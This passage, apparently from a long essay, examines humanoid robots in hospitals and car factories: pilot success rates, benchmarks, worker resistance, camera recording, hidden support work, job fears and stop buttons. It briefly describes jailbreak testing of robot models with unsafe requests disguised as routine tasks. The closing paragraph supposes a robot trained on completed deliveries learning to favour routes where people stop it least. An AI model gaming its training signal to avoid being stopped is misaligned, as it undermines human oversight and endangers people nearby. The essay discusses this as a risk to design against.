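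Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) ("DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5") points out that Google didn't disclose how long the robots worked, how many attempts they made or how fast the line ran. The pace greatly affects how many failures people nearby would have to deal with. At one bracket a minute, a 4 per cent failure rate would leave them about 19 brackets in an eight-hour shift. At one every ten seconds, it would leave about 115.

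Success also varies widely between tasks that look alike. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google's own figures for the previous model show that a robot succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in.

General-purpose language models can now control humanoids too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested models on a simulated Unitree G1. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then ten scored attempts per task in new rooms. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into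 a washing machine. A robot with these skills could walk to a linen cupboard much more reliably than it could put the linen away.

These limits may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that ranks robot-control software, tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Language models hold the top two places in the ranking, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, had said that language had nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved. At the recent pace, Playground projects, the best system would be completing 90 per cent of one benchmark's hardest tasks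 twelve months later. Each task would cost about $12, which is probably enough for a hospital to employ a porter for half an hour.

Carmakers are piloting humanoid robots. Volvo is training Hexagon's Aeon humanoids to place components in two fixtures at its Ghent factory, and plans a wider pilot for the first half of 2027 (Potter, *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*). King's *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots* (2026) describes a robot that can have different tools attached to its hands and can help make batteries. In Koetsier's *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026), Hexagon's president discusses going from pilots to a thousand humanoids in a single factory. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that people were still faster than such machines in August.

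The accounts of these pilots rely mainly on the companies. Volvo's manufacturing chief says the robots will take on the most physically demanding jobs. Renault, which is testing a humanoid at Douai, gives a similar reason, but Caradisiac, in *Plus de robots que de voitures* (2026) ("More robots than cars"), thinks the main aim is to cut costs against Chinese competitors. Google says automating parts sorting could give technicians more time for complex work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). We don't have accounts from the line workers in Ghent or the technicians in Germany, who could say whether placing parts in a fixture is one of the most demanding jobs and whether sorting brackets was a welcome rest from harder ones. Without them, predictions have to start from how people treated older and simpler machines.

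The robots in these pilots also don't choose their own tasks; people assign them, and the software works out how to do them. That takes more autonomy than finding the way to a ward, as a delivery robot does, but far less than deciding what needs doing there.

### Which findings depended on the old robots' limits?

The TUG delivery robot interrupted nurses on the oncology ward partly because it couldn't load itself, put anything away or detect that someone was on the phone. A humanoid that could open the cupboard and stack the linen would remove the main reason for calling anybody. It would still take up room in the corridor, and for longer if it was slow. It might also ask questions that the TUG didn't, such as which of two patients needed a pump. A nurse would have to stop and think about that, whereas she could learn to ignore the TUG's announcements because they were always much the same.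 The talking crash cart reduced effort, but its operators used it to help people who were already looking for something.

Staff and pilots clashed over the Texai telepresence robot because one side might see it as a telephone and the other as a person's body. An autonomous robot has no pilot who could feel incapacitated when a coworker stops it. But participants in the Snackbot study didn't know the robot had a hidden operator, and an officemate still told one of them off for making it feel bad. The conflict may therefore shift to one between coworkers who are polite to the robot and coworkers who shove it aside. Fluent speech could cause a more practical misunderstanding. If the robot says it will bring the linen by ten, one nurse may rely on this as she would on a porter's promise, while another treats it as an estimate, like the arrival time on a satnav.

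Workers' concerns about being recorded do not depend on the robot having limited abilities, and autonomy will probably increase them. A robot can avoid people using only a laser scanner, but one that handles objects generally needs cameras, and its maker wants to use the video to improve it. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) describes "physical AI" as technology that collects data in the real world so that it can make decisions autonomously, and plans to use data from its factories and logistics for further training. In Ghent, Aeon learns a task by watching it done and then copying it. A skilled worker who demonstrates the task is recorded deliberately, because the company wants to capture her skill. She may reasonably ask what she will get in return, as the garment workers near Delhi did.

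Much of the hidden work of supporting robots, such as opening doors for them, arose from the limits of earlier machines. More capable robots may still need help, because small failure rates add up when a job has many steps. Suppose a delivery takes six steps, such as opening a door and lifting a box, and the robot manages each with the 96 per cent success rate of the Mercedes test. If the failures are independent and the robot can't recover from them, it completes 0.96⁶, or about 78 per cent, of its deliveries, and someone has to help with more than one in five. At 99.5 per cent per step, it completes 97 per cent. Robots that can retry failed steps will do better.

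Managers will also give a more capable robot more to do. If it needs help half as often per task but does three times as many tasks, staff will help it 50 per cent more often. Some of the work also moves to people whom staff don't see. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that robots learn a task after somebody has guided them through it hundreds of times. A nurse may no longer need to help the robot because people elsewhere spent weeks in headsets training it.

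Of all the findings, the one about the threat to jobs depended most on the limits of earlier robots. Couriers in Seoul weren't worried about a delivery robot that was slow and couldn't work in the rain. Factories already have five million robots, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but a typical one is an arm fixed in place, so workers can see which jobs it affects. A humanoid that carries linen this year might mop floors or measure blood pressure next year. Cleaners and nursing assistants would then have good reason to watch how the hospital treats its porters. Hyundai's union is worried, and so is the United Auto Workers in the United States, which expects AI robots to threaten car jobs and wants "a cut", according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026).

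The Scottish hospitals could promise their porters similar jobs, but a general-purpose robot might be able to learn those too.

Employers and the law, not the robots' limitations, left workers without a say. Greater autonomy mainly changes when workers need one. A hospital can consult porters once about a linen robot because the robot will still be carrying linen in five years. If a robot can take on new tasks, one consultation won't cover them.

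| Mechanism | What autonomy changes | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The robot can load and unload itself | Fewer calls for help, but busy units still complain more than calm ones | Fairly high | After several months, busy and calm units in the same hospital complain equally often |
| Person or object | No pilot, and fluent speech | Coworkers disagree about how to treat the robot and how far to rely on what it tells them | Low | Nearly everyone treats it like ordinary equipment |
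| Recording | More cameras, and video that is useful for training | Objections depend mainly on who uses the video and for what | Moderate | People object just as much to a robot that they know stores nothing |
| Hidden support work | Fewer failures per task, but more tasks | Help per task falls, while total help stays the same or rises at first | Moderate | Observers time the help and find that the total falls even as managers add tasks |
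| Job threat | One machine can learn several jobs | Worry spreads to occupations whose work the robot doesn't yet do | High for worry, low for sabotage | Cleaners and assistants are no more worried after the robot takes over the porters' work |
| Lack of voice | Tasks change after installation | Disputes break out over new tasks, even where staff accepted the original ones | Moderate | Staff whom managers consulted only once accept new tasks as readily as staff whom they consult each time |

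The prediction about interruption deserves more confidence than most because findings from several hospitals with different robots support it, and because a humanoid would have to move through the same crowded corridors. The evidence for the prediction about disagreement among coworkers comes largely from one hallway in a university building.

### Updates, orders and obstruction

A robot's abilities can change within months. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra hits embodied models hard again") reports tests by the robotics company XDOF in which AI models controlled two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with one OpenAI model to 41.2 per cent with its successor two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

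Workers who keep having to rescue a robot would welcome an improvement on that scale, but it also means that what they have learned about the robot can go out of date. If a robot's software improves twice a year, staff who gave up on it in spring may not notice that it has become useful by autumn. It is more dangerous if staff rely on something the robot no longer does. A porter who knows that the robot always stops before a doorway will step out in front of it, and an update could change that behaviour. A robot might also change without an update. The models in Artificial Analysis' test kept the notes and code they wrote during practice, and robots that did the same at work could come to behave differently on different wards.

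Hospitals could treat a major update much like the arrival of a new robot, with notice, a trial and a chance to object. This would slow improvements down, and most updates will be too small to justify it. Hospitals might sensibly reserve the process for updates that change how the robot moves around people or give it a task that somebody now does.

The lack of a pilot matters more as the robot makes more of its own choices. The TUG had no pilot either, but somebody had set its timetable. If a humanoid chooses its own way through a ward and blocks a bed, the manager may not know why. A nurse will be able to tell the robot to move, which she couldn't do with the TUG. But *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on AI agents that control robots, notes that language models take a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Even ten seconds is a long wait for somebody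 pushing a patient to an operating room.

People will still look for someone to blame, probably the ward manager or whoever last gave the robot an instruction, even if neither had any influence over what went wrong. Naming one person on each shift as responsible for the robot would give staff somebody to call, provided that person can also restrict the robot or send it away.

A more capable robot could also respond when people obstruct it. A TUG stopped when it met a badly parked trolley. A humanoid might go round the trolley, ask someone to move it, send a manager a photograph or push it out of the way. Going round is usually best. Pushing could seriously injure a patient if the robot has mistaken their drip stand for a trolley. Sending photographs would turn a delivery robot into a device that reports on staff, which would give them a new reason to cover its camera. The software might also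 learn to avoid a corridor where people keep blocking the robot, in which case the porters would have changed its route without any formal discussion.

Workers could sabotage more autonomous robots just by giving them instructions. The workers Beane studied had to move a robot to the basement themselves, whereas a humanoid might go there if someone told it to. Robot makers already test for "jailbreaks", which are instructions that get around a system's safety rules. Google's new test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, uses unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. Google also reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model resists 99.5 per cent of jailbreaks, against 82 per cent for an earlier model, although Argon isn't the model that moved the robots' hands at Mercedes. Such safeguards wouldn't stop a porter from sending the robot to wait in the basement, because that request is safe and of a kind the robot should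 normally obey. The hospital could have the robot take orders only from authorised staff, but then a visitor stuck behind it in a doorway couldn't get it to move.

### One humanoid on two wards

A hospital might buy humanoids to deliver supplies to its oncology and post-natal wards. The robots collect linen, walk to the ward and put it in the cupboard. Each ward gets 20 deliveries a day, which used to take a porter eight minutes each, so the robots save porters 160 minutes a day per ward. They need help with one delivery in ten on the calm post-natal ward and one in five on the oncology ward, where more trolleys and people are in the way. Helping a robot takes five minutes each time. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the wards follows the earlier fieldwork.

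Post-natal staff then spend 10 minutes a day helping the robot, and oncology staff spend 20. The hospital still saves a net 150 minutes a day on the post-natal ward and 140 on the oncology ward, but only the porters' department gains time, because the nurses have to help the robot. On the oncology ward, this means four separate interruptions a day, some of which will come while nurses are preparing medicines.

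First, suppose the hospital guarantees porters' jobs and income and has them use the time they save to move patients. The oncology ward in Mutlu's study had the most reason to dislike the robot, but it could also gain the most if porters took over even some of the trips to the operating room that kept interrupting its staff. The post-natal staff would probably accept the robot within weeks. The oncology staff would keep complaining about it, but most would put up with it as long as the porters came. If the hospital sent the porters elsewhere, the nurses would have the interruptions without the help, and some would start fetching the linen themselves.

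Without a guarantee, the robots do the same work, but the hospital doesn't replace porters who leave. The post-natal nurses still like the robot, because little has changed for them. The porters have a reason to resist on both wards, and because they know which lift jams and where trolleys pile up, they can hinder the robot without damaging it. If they stop clearing the route, the robot on the oncology ward might need help with two deliveries in five, which would interrupt the nurses eight times a day and take 40 minutes of their time. The nurses would then have a reason to stop using it too, as the kitchen staff did in the Danish basement. Open hostility is most likely on the oncology ward without the guarantee.

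A manager who surveyed only the post-natal nurses would find them content in both cases and might conclude that the guarantee was a waste of money. To see its effect, the manager would have to ask the porters or count how often the robot's route was blocked.

Suppose an update lets the robot measure temperature and blood pressure. The job guarantee covered only porters, because only they carried linen. The nursing assistants, who have been freeing the robot from corners for six months, now have reason to worry about their own jobs. If fear of losing work drives resistance, they should start helping the robot less, even on the friendly post-natal ward. If they help it as much as before, the earlier hospital studies probably overstated the importance of job security. A guarantee that protected people's jobs whatever the robot learned to do would avoid the problem, but it would cost more and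 be harder for a shrinking hospital to keep.

### When resistance becomes a hazard

Covering a delivery robot's sensors usually delays it. Doing the same to a humanoid carrying a box in both hands is more dangerous, because it may no longer detect somebody crouching in front of it. A well-designed robot will stop if it can't see properly, but it may then block a fire door. Workers who cover a camera to avoid being filmed may not intend to disable anything. If the hospital wants the sensors clear, it will first have to decide what happens to the video.

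Over time, workers may also start to ignore a robot's alerts. A nurse who has heard a few hundred messages that the linen has arrived may ignore the same voice when the robot reports that it has spilled cleaning fluid by the stairs. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having the robot stay silent about routine deliveries and use a distinct sound for hazards. Makers may be reluctant to do this because a talkative robot is more impressive in a demonstration.

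### When kindness hides faults

Workers who help a robot without telling anyone can also make it less safe. If eight out of 100 deliveries go wrong and staff quietly fix six of them, perhaps by picking up a dropped box or turning the robot away from the stairs, the log will show 98 successes. Logs could easily be most misleading on the wards where staff are friendliest to the robot. A manager who trusts the log might extend deliveries to the night shift, when fewer people are around to fix such failures.

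The same doubt applies to success rates from pilot projects. A rate of 96 per cent could mean that the robot did the job alone that often, or that it did so with a technician standing by to nudge a bracket into place. Employers could ask makers for the rate of unaided successes and the number of times people stepped in.

Getting staff to report each rescue is hard because the report may take longer than the rescue. Pressing a button on the robot to record "I had to help" would take a second. Staff who are fond of the robot may still not press it if they think managers will take the robot away, and those who fear for their jobs may press it too often. A researcher could check the count by spending a few shifts on the ward. The hospital should also treat helping the robot as part of somebody's job, since staff have little reason to record work that isn't officially recognized.

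### The stop button

Anyone near a robot needs to be able to stop it, including visitors and staff who never use it. Some workers will press the stop button in protest or to get a few minutes' peace. If a hospital tried to discourage this by asking for an explanation each time or recording who pressed the button, people would hesitate when they needed to stop the robot.

If a needless stop wastes five minutes and an injury is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, it is worth stopping the robot whenever the chance of injury is above roughly 5 in 10,000. For a nurse who also expects every stop to lead to an awkward half-hour with her manager, the threshold is seven times as high, at roughly 35 in 10,000.

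If there is no penalty for pressing the stop button, porters may press it too often. A robot stopped 40 times a shift will deliver very little, and if it is carrying blood samples, patients may suffer. The hospital can record where and when people press the button without recording who they are. If the robot is stopped ten times a day at one junction, the reason could be a blind corner or angry porters, and the manager can find out by talking to the people who work there. An employer can also forbid staff to cover the cameras without discouraging them from using the button, because a robot with covered cameras may keep moving, while a stopped robot stays still.

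A second control, a "not now" button that sent the robot away for 15 minutes, could reduce misuse of the emergency stop. It would give a busy nurse a harmless way to refuse the robot, much as the shops in Seoul could turn off robot orders when they were busy. If staff had this button and still used the emergency stop when there was no danger, managers would have better evidence that staff objected to the robot itself and not its timing.

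Stopping a humanoid is also a harder engineering problem than stopping a cart. A cart stays where it is when the power goes off, but a robot on two legs may fall, possibly on the person who pressed the button. It needs a way to settle into a stable position and somewhere to put whatever it is carrying. If a robot is trained on how many deliveries it completes, it may learn to use the routes and hours where people stop it least, even if they stop it less only because nobody is around to see a fault. Its maker would have to make sure that stops never count against the robot in training, and test this again after every major update.
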